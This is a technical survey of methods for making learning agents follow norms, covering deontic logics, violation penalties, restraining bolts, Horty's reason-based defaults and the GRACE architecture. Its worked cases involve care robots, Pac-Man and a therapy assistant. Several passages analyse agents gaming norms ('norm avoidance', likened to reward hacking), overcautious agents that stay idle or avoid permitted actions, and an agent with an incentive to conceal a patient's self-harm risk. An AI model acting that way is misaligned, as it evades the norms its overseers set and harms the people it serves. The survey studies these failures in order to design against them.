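A supervisor can count violations only relative to a description of the situation, and the agent's description may be incomplete. Engesser and Ciabattoni address this with a *doxastic* deontic logic, which covers beliefs as well as duties. In their example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass (weight 1), but it must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and it doesn't know whether one is.

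For each decision, the method adds up the weights of the norms violated in each situation compatible with the car's beliefs. It then picks the decision whose highest total is lowest. Moving right could give a total of 2, while staying put gives 1 whether or not the lane is empty, so the car stays put. If the lane was empty, the car has blocked the emergency vehicle needlessly, because moving right would have violated no norms.

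Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic, and an average would wrongly treat all the situations as equally likely. But a car often has some estimate of the probabilities. If the chance of a cyclist is p, moving right has an expected penalty of 2p, which is lower than the penalty of 1 for staying in place whenever p is below one half. Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach would then move the car right at a 10 percent chance of a cyclist, which seems reckless, while the worst-case rule keeps it in place at a chance of one in a million. The recklessness comes from the weights, since hitting a cyclist is surely more than twice as bad as delaying an ambulance. The worst-case rule would be too cautious under any weights that put the cyclist first, because it ignores probabilities.

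Designers can also make the norms depend on the agent's beliefs, for example "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". These two conditions can never both hold, so the norms don't conflict and need no ranking. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that when norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are true, the decision the agent judges best is in fact the best. Standard optimisation software can then find that decision, though they haven't yet implemented or tested this.

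Under the rewritten norms, a car with poor sensors rarely has a duty to make way for an ambulance, because it can rarely rule out a cyclist. It can therefore hold up ambulances without logging a violation. A norm base of this kind probably needs a further duty to check whether a cyclist is present.

### The robot that dithered

All these methods can produce ties. If two patients each need an immediate call and the robot can make only one, the two choices tie on the count, the weighted sum and the strict order.

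Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested such a case with small wheeled robots. Robot A had a hand-written controller and a built-in simulator. Every half second, it simulated about 30 possible actions, looking 10 seconds ahead, to predict what would happen to itself and the other robots. A second robot stood in for a person and headed for a "hole" that only A could detect. In every run, A rescued it by driving into its path, which made it swerve away.

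The researchers then added a second "person", equally far from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account of the tests, gives these results for 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

Robot A had time to save at least one of the two, but in many of the failed runs it started towards one, detected the other, and turned. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this to the half-second cycle, which let the robot continually change its decision. In the successful runs, small differences in starting position and timing usually broke the tie. The team had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should write it.

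The repeated decisions did more damage than the tie, because A would probably have saved one robot if it had kept to either choice. A supervisor that rescores actions at every step carries the same risk, so it needs to store its choice and keep to it until the relevant facts change.

### Who or what should break a tie

Mīmāṃsā thinkers accepted an arbitrary choice between two commands, called *vikalpa*, but only as a late resort. The Indian Philosophy Blog's *Four ways to deal with deontic conflicts* (2020) ranks it below reinterpreting the commands to remove the conflict and below suspending the more general command, but above leaving the commands unfulfilled. A random choice between two patients gives each the same chance, but the robot must draw once and keep the result. If it flipped a coin every half second, the chance of ten flips in a row favouring the same patient would be 1 in 512.

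Neufeld and colleagues send all the tied actions to the learned policy, which picks the one with the highest expected reward. This uses information that the rules leave out, such as which patient is closer, but it also lets the reward influence the choice. If the doctor persuades one patient half the time and the other one time in five, then with the earlier rewards (10 points for a dose taken, minus 1 for a call), a call about the first patient is worth 4 points and a call about the second is worth 1. The robot will always call about the more persuadable patient first, although both are in equal danger. GRACE, the system of Jahn and colleagues, likewise leaves its unresolved therapy case to the underlying agent.

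Refusing to choose helps only if doing nothing is safe. When Pac-Man is between two ghosts, standing still counts as eating one, and when the care robot withdraws, it breaks the grave duty. A supervisor should therefore score inaction like any other action.

The supervisor can ask a person to choose, supplying a list of the tied actions and the duties each would break. A nurse, for example, can weigh things that nobody wrote into the norm base. But there may not be time to ask. Cal State Fullerton's *The Ethical Choice of Disaster Response Robots* includes scenarios so urgent that the robot has to act without supervision, and Winfield's robot had only seconds. A missed blood thinner probably leaves enough time, but asking a nurse what to do about a refusal discloses the refusal. The designers could add a strong permission for such questions, limited to the staff on duty. They also have to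 set how long the robot waits and what it does if nobody answers. For the two patients who both need a call, a single random draw is a better default than waiting.

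## Training a policy with penalties for broken duties

A filter can let an agent get into a dilemma, as the Pac-Man tests showed. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) describes a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road it may not enter. The car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had learned about the ban in training would have taken a different street.

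Designers who want to train an agent this way have to decide when it should lose points, and how many.

### Penalties from a theorem prover

In Neufeld's 2022 version of the method, the supervisor's theorem prover decides which actions are forbidden. The agent receives a penalty p for each forbidden action it takes, and it learns to estimate each action's penalty separately from its ordinary reward. It then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward from among those with the lowest estimated penalty.

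This is why the size of the penalty, p, doesn't affect which policy is best. Doubling p doubles every penalty estimate and leaves their order unchanged. The argument depends on keeping the two scores separate.

Neufeld tested the method on a tiny Pac-Man grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The norm base required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games, with or without the run-time filter:

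| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Penalties alone cut ghost-eating to about a sixth, and using both did best on almost every measure. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agents ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games with the filter, 34 with penalties, and 21 with both. The difference between 43 and 34 could easily be due to chance.

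A trained policy also needs inputs that represent whatever its norms refer to. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze, the penalised agent kept avoiding them. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it couldn't learn a norm that depends on colour. With a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and only 0.02 orange ones. The filter didn't have this problem because the prover receives its own facts.

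### Counting violations

The 2022 method penalises every forbidden action equally, which is a problem when the agent can't avoid a breach. Neufeld shows this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas of the map. A "pacifist" norm base forbids the merchant to enter these areas and requires it to negotiate by giving up its goods if attacked there.

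On the test map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area. Fighting breaks both norms and unloading the goods breaks only the first, but both carry the same penalty. The merchant therefore fights and keeps its goods.

Neufeld's 2024 version counts violations, which required a new definition of a violation. In the earlier version, an action was a violation only if the prover could show that the action itself was forbidden. Now a violation occurs when the prover derives a duty and can't derive that the agent fulfils it. The new definition also covers duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. For example, if unloading and singing both count as negotiating, the prover assumes that the merchant sings, derives that it has negotiated, and finds no violation of the duty to negotiate.

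The agent then chooses in this order:

1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected future steps that contain a violation. Later steps count slightly less.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. It takes the one with the highest expected reward.

With this rule, the merchant unloads its goods in the first dangerous area and avoids the second. But on another map it enters a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because the detour passes through two others. Committing one breach to avoid two is easy to defend in a game, but less so when a care robot presses a patient tonight to avoid two breaches it expects to commit tomorrow, since the prediction may be wrong.

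The first step of the rule also counts the time steps at which the robot breaks any duty, not the number of duties it breaks. Discounting aside, the robot would therefore break five duties at one time step to avoid breaking one duty at each of two.

Running the prover throughout training is slow, so Neufeld also computes its verdicts in advance for every combination of labels that the norms mention. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra label, so 20 labels give more than a million combinations for every action.

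The prover judges one moment at a time, so none of these versions can handle a duty with a deadline.

### Why temporal logic can't state a duty

Linear temporal logic can describe deadlines. Researchers who train agents often use a version for finite *traces*, which record what was true at each step of, for example, one game or one hospital shift. The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point", and "a U b" means that a stays true until b becomes true.

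The formula □(harmLikely → notify) describes shifts in which the robot notifies the doctor whenever harm is likely. It doesn't faithfully express the duty to tell the doctor, because if harm is likely and the robot stays silent, the formula is false, whereas the obligation O(notify) still holds and the robot has violated it. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan accept that no formula of this logic faithfully expresses an obligation. They instead use formulas to describe violations and attach a penalty to each. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that calling something obligatory means that failing to do it leads to a sanction.

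Their scheme covers three kinds of duty, illustrated here with the care robot:

| Kind of duty | Example | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Don't remind a patient who is refusing | ◇(refused ∧ remind) |
| Maintained until a deadline | Don't press the patient for an hour after a refusal | ◇(refused ∧ (¬hourPassed U press)) |
| Achieved before a deadline | Notify the doctor within an hour once harm is likely | ◇(harmLikely ∧ (¬notify U hourPassed)) |

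Software turns each formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The automaton for the last duty starts in a "nothing due" state. When harm becomes likely, it moves to "call due". If the robot notifies the doctor, it goes back to "nothing due". If the hour passes first, it moves to "violated" and the robot loses points.

The policy receives the automaton's current state as an input because two moments that look alike to the robot's sensors could differ in whether a call is due. With this input, training can teach the robot to call early, even when the deadline is many steps away.

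The automaton must be able to detect repeated violations, but its formula becomes true at the first violation and stays true. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton to its first state after each violation. For a duty that the agent must maintain, they instead return the automaton to the state just before the breach, because the duty is still in force. They report that without resets, a merchant forced through one dangerous area would have had no reason to avoid the next.

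### Normative restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019, naming it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward that the agent earns by satisfying it. In the *normative restraining bolt* of Neufeld and colleagues, the formulas instead describe violations, and the agent receives a penalty when it satisfies one.

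Rewarding compliance instead of penalizing violations can backfire. An agent complies with a ban on taking wood at every step when it isn't taking wood, including steps when it does nothing useful. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, a merchant on a small map earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it. It also earns r points for each step on which it doesn't break the ban, and points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay.

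Taking the wood would bring 50 points at once and 100 more six steps later. Obeying the ban is better only if the reward r is greater than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103. But the merchant can also stay in a dangerous area, fail to escape 15 times, and collect r points each time. Finishing the journey is better than this only if r is below about 60. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so the merchant either takes the wood or lets bandits attack it until the game stops it.

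If the merchant instead loses r points for taking wood, it earns nothing by waiting. Only the first condition then remains, and any penalty above 103 points satisfies it.

Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for their case studies by trial and error. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate there. It learned to unload its goods in the area it couldn't avoid and to stay out of the other. Because each formula has its own penalty, the second norm still matters after the merchant breaks the first, whereas it becomes irrelevant when engineers combine both into one temporal specification.

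The method handles permissions by returning the penalty points. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood beforehand, and it took wood exactly once. In a third test, it lost 50 points for not reaching the market before sunset, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. These are single trajectories on one small map, so they show what the method can express but not how reliable it is.

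### Finding the penalties by calculation

Trial and error becomes unwieldy when several norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns one estimate of future violations for each norm, plus an estimate of its ordinary reward.

A policy is *maximally compliant* if no other policy does better on any of the norms, from any state. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected number of violations of every norm at once, with later violations counting slightly less. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because each violation scores −1, so maximising the total score for a norm minimises its violations.

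Under the second theorem, a maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms. This condition excludes dilemmas, so the theorem doesn't cover the blood-thinner case, where no action is best for both duties.

For such cases, Neufeld and colleagues add a ranking, which turns the bolt into an *ordered* one. They keep only the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrow these down by the second norm, and so on. They prove that some policy always survives this process. An algorithm then finds penalties that will make an ordinary learner adopt it:

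1. A method called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are best for at least one set of positive penalties.
2. The program picks the policy that the ranking favours.
3. Linear programming finds the smallest penalties under which this policy outscores all the others.

Suppose the care robot's top duty is to tell the doctor about likely harm, with penalty r₁, and its lower duty is to respect refusals, with penalty r₂. The ranking favours policy A:

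| Policy | Top duty broken | Lower duty broken | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 − r₂ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 − r₁ |
| C | 0 | 2 | 18 | 18 − 2r₂ |

A beats C only if r₂ is above 8, and it beats B only if r₁ exceeds r₂ by more than 20. The smallest suitable penalties are therefore just over 8 for r₂ and just over 28 for r₁.

In the main case study, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market by sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, one of which lay on the way to the market. When only the norm about dangerous areas applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. When both norms applied, it crossed the first dangerous area and reached the market on time. It avoided the second dangerous area, even though that area lay on a path with more resources.

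The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering danger, so the lower-priority norm had the larger penalty. The merchant already earns points at the market, so it probably needs only a small penalty to go there, but a large one to give up the resources beyond the second area. The penalties measure how strong the agent's incentive is to break each norm, so an auditor who read them as a ranking of the norms would get the order backwards.

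For the pacifist norms, the algorithm found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, while the researchers had chosen 5 and 120 by hand. Both pairs produced the behaviour the researchers wanted.

Separate estimates also make norms easier to change, because the agent can suspend a norm by giving its estimate a weight of 0. In one test, a permission to take a first piece of wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. This method works only for norms that the agent met in training. The remaining estimates also assume that the agent will keep following the old policy, so a larger change might make it hesitate, as the delivery robot did outside the closed lounge.

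For the two norms in the main case study, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

### Penalties for neural networks

This calculation is infeasible for a game like Pac-Man, so in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues replaced it with a search. They tried 100 sets of penalties, with the penalty for each norm between 50 and 5,000 points. For each set, they trained five neural-network policies, ran 1,000 games with each policy, and scored the results. Training a policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the search for a single norm base can take 2,500 core-hours.

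The experiments used two standard learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and included conflicting norms. Besides the vegan norm, a higher-ranked "hungry" norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, so an agent could do no better than to eat exactly one ghost per game. A third norm required Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost.

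| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry violations per game | Vegan violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Hungry, vegan, stop | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% |
| Hungry, vegan, stop | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% |

PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game and almost never broke the rule about stopping. With the same penalties, DQN mostly obeyed the less important norm and lost four games in five. The search had used PPO for these norm bases, so penalties that suit one learning algorithm may fail with another.

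A low violation count can also result from excessive caution. When the norms protected only the orange ghost, PPO broke them less often than DQN (0.02 against 0.05 times per game). But it also ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 for a PPO agent without norms and 1.90 for DQN under the same norms. By avoiding blue ghosts it was allowed to eat, PPO gave up about 250 points per game. Neufeld and colleagues think that it had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

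Agents that learned from images of the game violated the vegan norm about once per 1,000 games. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, because the penalty for missing the hungry deadline comes long after the choices that caused it. The labels came straight from the game rather than from the images, so these tests don't cover missed or false labels.

### The car that stays in the garage

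The same work argues against ranking duties in a strict order. Suppose a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions. The car has no risk of a collision in its garage and some risk on any trip. Under a strict order, no benefit can make up for even the smallest increase in that risk, so the car never leaves the garage, even when its passenger asks it to or a lower norm requires it.

This happened in 2022 when Neufeld gave the penalty estimate strict priority in the larger Pac-Man maze. Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it couldn't eat a ghost.

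Neufeld and colleagues relax the strict ranking of norms. They score a policy by adding its share of the maximum reward to a weighted term for each norm, which is the share of possible violations that the policy avoids. They multiply this share by a number b for a norm of rank 1, by b² for a norm of rank 2, and so on. If b is large enough, the score reproduces the strict ranking. With a small b, a big improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one.

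Take a care robot that must above all avoid bumping into patients (rank 2) and must also remind them about their medicine (rank 1). It can stay on its charger or do its rounds:

| | Days without a collision | Reminders given | Share of maximum reward | Score if b = 10 | Score if b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Do the rounds | 99.9% | 95% | 0.8 | 110.2 | 999,950.8 |

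The robot works if b is 10 and stays on its charger if b is 1,000. The switch comes at about 951.

In the Pac-Man experiments, the search used b = 10. Raising b only marginally improved compliance with the hungry norm and led to many more violations of the norm protecting the orange ghost. That is a good reason to relax the order in Pac-Man. But with b = 10, the care robot in the table would still do its rounds even if it bumped into someone on one day in ten, since 90 + 9.5 + 0.8 is more than 100. Few hospitals would accept that, and they couldn't foresee it from the phrase "collisions rank above reminders". A small b avoids paralysis, but it also determines how the duties trade off against each other, and somebody should check that trade-off against realistic figures.

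### Setting an acceptable risk

Designers can instead state how much risk they accept. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) express the agent's task as a reward and its duty as a probabilistic condition, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid hazards until you reach the goal". The agent looks for the highest-reward policy that meets the condition. A car that has to avoid collisions with a probability of 0.999999 per trip could leave the garage if it drives safely enough.

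The paper's example is a home care robot that earns more reward the faster it gets through a medicine reminder, a shower and breakfast. The fastest order may clash with what the household expects. Breakfast usually follows the shower, medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Building all this into a reward without side effects would be hard.

The duties come from a logic called expected act utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever results from taking the action with the highest expected value. This implies a second reward from which the duty follows, but designers have to specify only the condition the duty requires. A program can test that condition by *model checking*, which uses a model of the environment to calculate how likely a policy is to satisfy it.

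The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the condition. In each state, it calculates the chance of satisfying the condition after each action and discards those whose chance is below the threshold. It then switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it is better than the current one, and repeats this until the policy stops changing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that this ends in a local optimum, where no single permitted switch would raise the reward. That policy can be far from the best one: on a grid with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26 points when the best was worth 79. Adding random actions helped, but on a second task on the same grid the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

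The proof also appears to have a gap. The algorithm applies the threshold in each state separately, so risks that are acceptable in each state can add up to more than the threshold allows overall. Suppose a robot must have at least an 85 percent chance of delivering medicine on time. It has a 90 percent chance of reaching the ward, where one route always succeeds and a more rewarding one succeeds 86 percent of the time. The more rewarding route meets the threshold in the ward, but choosing it makes the chance of success from the start 0.9 × 0.86, or about 77 percent. Designers should therefore check the finished policy again from its starting state, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

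The method also needs the probability of every outcome in advance, and it sets conflicts between norms aside.

### Learning to switch a norm off

An agent that loses points only for violations can also gain by bringing about a condition that defeats a norm, then doing what the norm would have forbidden. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers intended.

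Suppose the care robot's norm base counts a refusal only if the patient is competent. In training, the robot learns that patients it wakes at three in the morning are often confused. Their refusals then don't count, so the ban on pressing never applies. If waking a patient carries a 1-point penalty and half of the confused patients give in, earning the robot 10 points each time, the expected reward for waking and pressing a confused patient is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points, compared with 0 for withdrawing. Raising the penalty for pressing makes no difference, because the robot never incurs it. A run-time filter would also let the reminder through, and the log would contain no violation.

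An agent that breaks a duty under an exception does not always deserve a penalty. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital and deserves no punishment. But Neufeld suggests that a penalty might be appropriate if the agent's own actions created the conflict.

Alcaraz compares several remedies in scenarios that differ in whether the agent or something outside it defeats the norm, and in whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists. Some scenarios also include a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm.

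These last cases are especially awkward because a robot that has to wake a patient at 3 a.m. for an antibiotic causes the same confusion as one that wakes patients to get round their refusals. Penalizing the confusion would punish the first robot for doing its job. Without a penalty, it could use the antibiotic round to press the patient about a vitamin pill refused at dinner. To tell the two cases apart, the designers would need to know both that the robot caused the exception and whether it would have woken the patient if the refusal had still counted.

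## Ranking duties by reasons and corrected cases

Most of the methods so far require designers to rank or weigh the duties before the agent meets a conflict. Some researchers instead let an agent start with few or no rules and add more whenever a person tells it what it should have done and why. They record each explanation in a logic of reasons that the philosopher John Horty developed.

### Reasons as default rules

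A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. In the blood-thinner case, the refusal is a reason for the care robot to respect the patient's wish, and the likely harm is a reason to report the missed dose. Horty (2012) represents reasons as *defaults*, a kind of defeasible rule:

δ₁: refused → respect

δ₂: harmLikely → report

A default theory consists of a set of facts W, a set of defaults, and a priority order on the defaults, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ has priority. In the robot's case, W contains "refused", "harmLikely" and ¬(respect ∧ report), which means that the robot can't both respect and report.

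Horty calls any set of defaults that the robot might act on a *scenario*. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sets out the definitions that determine which scenarios are acceptable. For a scenario S:

- A default is *triggered* if its condition follows from W and the conclusions of the defaults in S.
- It is *conflicted* if W and those conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
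- It is *defeated* if a triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, together with W, rules out its own.

A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. With two defaults, there are only four scenarios to check:

| Scenario | Binding defaults without a ranking | Binding defaults if δ₁ < δ₂ |
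|---|---|---|
| Empty | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁, δ₂ | None | None |

With the ranking, the first and last columns match only in the third row, so the robot must report. Defeasible deontic logic gives the same answer.

Without the ranking, acting on δ₁ and acting on δ₂ are both proper scenarios. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, describes two ways to derive duties from such a case. The first accepts a duty if at least one proper scenario supports it, so the robot ought to respect the refusal and also ought to report. The second accepts only what every proper scenario supports, so the robot ought to either respect the refusal or report. Horty considers both methods viable.

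If a robot can make only one of two urgent calls, defeasible deontic logic would leave it with no duty to make either. Under Horty's second account, the robot must still make one of them.

However, an agent can't carry out "one or the other", so something still has to pick a scenario. Thomason notes that intentions have to be specific, and that the common part of several alternative plans may not be a coherent plan.

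### An agent that learns from corrections

Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz and colleagues proposed a reason-based agent in 2024, and Dargasz built and tested a version for a master's thesis. The agent starts with no rules about duties. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the labels that describe the situation and finds the defaults they trigger.
2. It checks which duties conflict. Two duties conflict if no available action complies with both.
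3. It computes the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random, so that it doesn't freeze.
4. It acts on the chosen scenario. If this includes a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separate policy trained for that task takes over. If it includes only duties to avoid something, a filter removes the unsafe actions and the ordinary policy chooses among the rest.
5. If an adviser objects, the agent receives the duty it should have followed and the reason for it. It adds the rule "reason → duty" if this is new, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on.

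Dargasz argues that the supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues reduces ethics to enforcing constraints. This is a fair criticism of the original filter, which could remove moves from a list but had no policy for carrying out a rescue. It applies less to the later agents that learned from penalties for missed deadlines.

### The bridge tests

Dargasz tested the agent in a simulated 7-by-7 grid, where it had to carry a package over a narrow bridge. One person crossed the same bridge, and the agent pushed them into the river if it collided with them. A second person walked along the far shore and might fall in. The adviser, a program with fixed rules, taught the agent not to push people, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first.

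After 100 episodes with this adviser, the agent had learned the rules and their ranking. In 1,000 test episodes, it always delivered the package. Someone fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them every time. It also pushed 44 people off the bridge, matching the number of episodes in which its two duties conflicted.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates how much weight the reward must give to ethical behaviour. This agent also delivered every package, completed all 874 rescues, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the second person would fall in, and waited there.

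Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because the agent relied on details of one simulation that wouldn't carry over to a real river. The adviser didn't know how long a person could stay afloat, so telling the agent to hurry was defensible. That is reasonable, but the pushes may not have saved any time. The agent pulls out the nearest person first, including anyone it has just pushed in, and pulling someone out takes an action, so waiting for the bridge to clear could be just as quick.

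In a further test, Dargasz started every episode in a position where the duties conflicted, and made drowning and pushing matters of chance. A collision pushed the person in half of the time. These are the results for 1,000 episodes at each level of risk:

| Chance of drowning per step | People pushed | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

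The agent followed the same ranking throughout. Dargasz counts this as a strength when the risk rises from 10 to 11 percent, since such a small change shouldn't reverse a moral priority. An agent trained on rewards might switch at any point, depending on the reward values its designers chose. But at 30 percent, the reason-based agent pushed people more often than it completed a rescue. Its rules couldn't take that into account because the label "person in the water" doesn't include the chance of reaching them alive.

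The reason-based agent coped better with a larger world of 9 by 9 cells, three bridges and four moving people. It completed 568 rescues in the 577 episodes that required one, and pushed 40 people in 40 conflicts. The calculation of the comparison agent's weights didn't finish within two hours.

Good reasons didn't always lead to good behaviour. Dargasz trained the agent in a version with two bridges, where one person always stood on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right bridge without retraining the agent. It pushed them 438 times in 1,000 episodes and never detected a conflict, because its collision-prediction network still made predictions as if the person were on the left. Inspecting the agent's rules would not have revealed the problem. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then reached its destination in only 586 episodes because its delivery policy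 still directed it towards the blocked bridge. After Dargasz retrained both the network and the delivery policy, the agent delivered every package.

The adviser and the agent also disagreed about what the duties required. The adviser expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid collisions. The adviser therefore kept objecting even when the agent had the right rules, and the agent ignored the objections.

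### How GRACE divides the work

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, extends this design to agents of almost any kind, including language models. It has three modules that act in turn. Leaving out each module's memory, three equations link them:

Φ = MM(o)

a′ = DMM(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

The *moral module* (MM) applies its reason theory, which consists of defaults and a priority order, to the observation o. It returns Φ, the set of permitted types of action, such as "report the risk". The *decision-making module* (DMM), which contains the learned agent, receives Φ and o and proposes a concrete action a′, such as dialling a particular number. The *guard* lets a′ through as the final action a only if it belongs to a permitted type.

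Only the moral module has to use explicit rules. The guard's check may be exact in simple settings, but it can be probabilistic when an action's effects are uncertain.

A *moral advisor* outside the three modules can be a user, a committee of experts or another system of rules. When the advisor objects, it supplies the agent's action, the type of action the agent should have taken, and the reason. The moral module then compares this feedback with Φ. If Φ had already excluded the action, the mistake came from the learned agent and the guard, and the moral module sends them this result. Otherwise it changes the reason theory. This check could prevent the confusion in the bridge tests, where the advisor kept correcting an agent whose rules were already right.

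### The therapy assistant, step by step

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules:

- *Privacy rule:* if information is sensitive, protect it.
- *Wish rule:* if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This has priority over the privacy rule.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is sensitive, which triggers the privacy rule. The message contains no explicit wish, and no rule mentions harm, so the moral module permits only "protect the location". The learned agent can't alert anyone effectively without disclosing where the patient is, so it does nothing. The guard approves because this doesn't disclose the location.

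The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module finds no such rule in its reason theory and adds one:

- *Harm rule:* if harm is foreseeable, report it.

It also ranks the new rule above every rule that was triggered in the case, which here means only the privacy rule.

Later the assistant receives the same message with a request not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule, but it is not ranked against the wish rule, so the moral module permits both options and the learned agent chooses between them.

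The example has a side effect that Jahn and colleagues don't discuss. Under Horty's definition, a rule is defeated as soon as a stronger conflicting rule is triggered, even if the agent doesn't act on the stronger one. The privacy rule is therefore missing from the permitted set even when the assistant decides not to intervene. Because the guard accepts any action that fits at least one permitted type, it could let the assistant mention the patient's location to a neighbour, as long as this didn't count as intervening. Designers could avoid this by suspending the privacy rule only when the assistant reports the risk.

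### Who should decide the open conflict

GRACE is supposed to keep moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of the agent's goal. But in the last step of the therapy case, Jahn and colleagues allow the learned agent to consider its own goal when it decides whether to report a risk of self-harm. If its training rewarded it for keeping patients in therapy, and patients tended to leave after it reported them, it would have an incentive to stay silent. This is the flattening problem again, although only for conflicts that the ranking leaves open.

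The separation is still useful here. The guard can reject a call to the wrong number, and the moral module's output shows that two duties conflicted. An advisor can also settle the conflict for later patients with one correction. None of this helps the patient who sent the message, since nobody has decided between the two options and so both are permitted.

The learned agent could estimate the danger without making the decision. Horty's logic has a version in which defaults can set the priorities of other defaults, so designers could write:

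highRisk → (wish rule ≺ harm rule)

¬highRisk → (harm rule ≺ wish rule)

The symbol ≺ means "has lower priority than". The language model would estimate the risk, and the rules would determine what follows from it. The estimate could still be wrong, but the patient's value to the model's training goal would no longer be a reason to stay silent.

Dargasz suggests, but didn't implement, the same technique for the bridge. The ban on pushing would have priority if the agent could obey it and still expect the rescue to go well enough. Otherwise, the duty to rescue would have priority. Dargasz calls thresholds like "well enough" "ethical hyper-parameters" and argues that the moral adviser should set them rather than the programmer. Because the threshold would appear in a rule, a reviewer could see it.

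### What GRACE has and hasn't shown

The therapy assistant is only an example, and the GRACE paper reports no experiments. It refers to two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, *rbama* for reinforcement learning and *guardiance* for language models, but gives no measurements from either.

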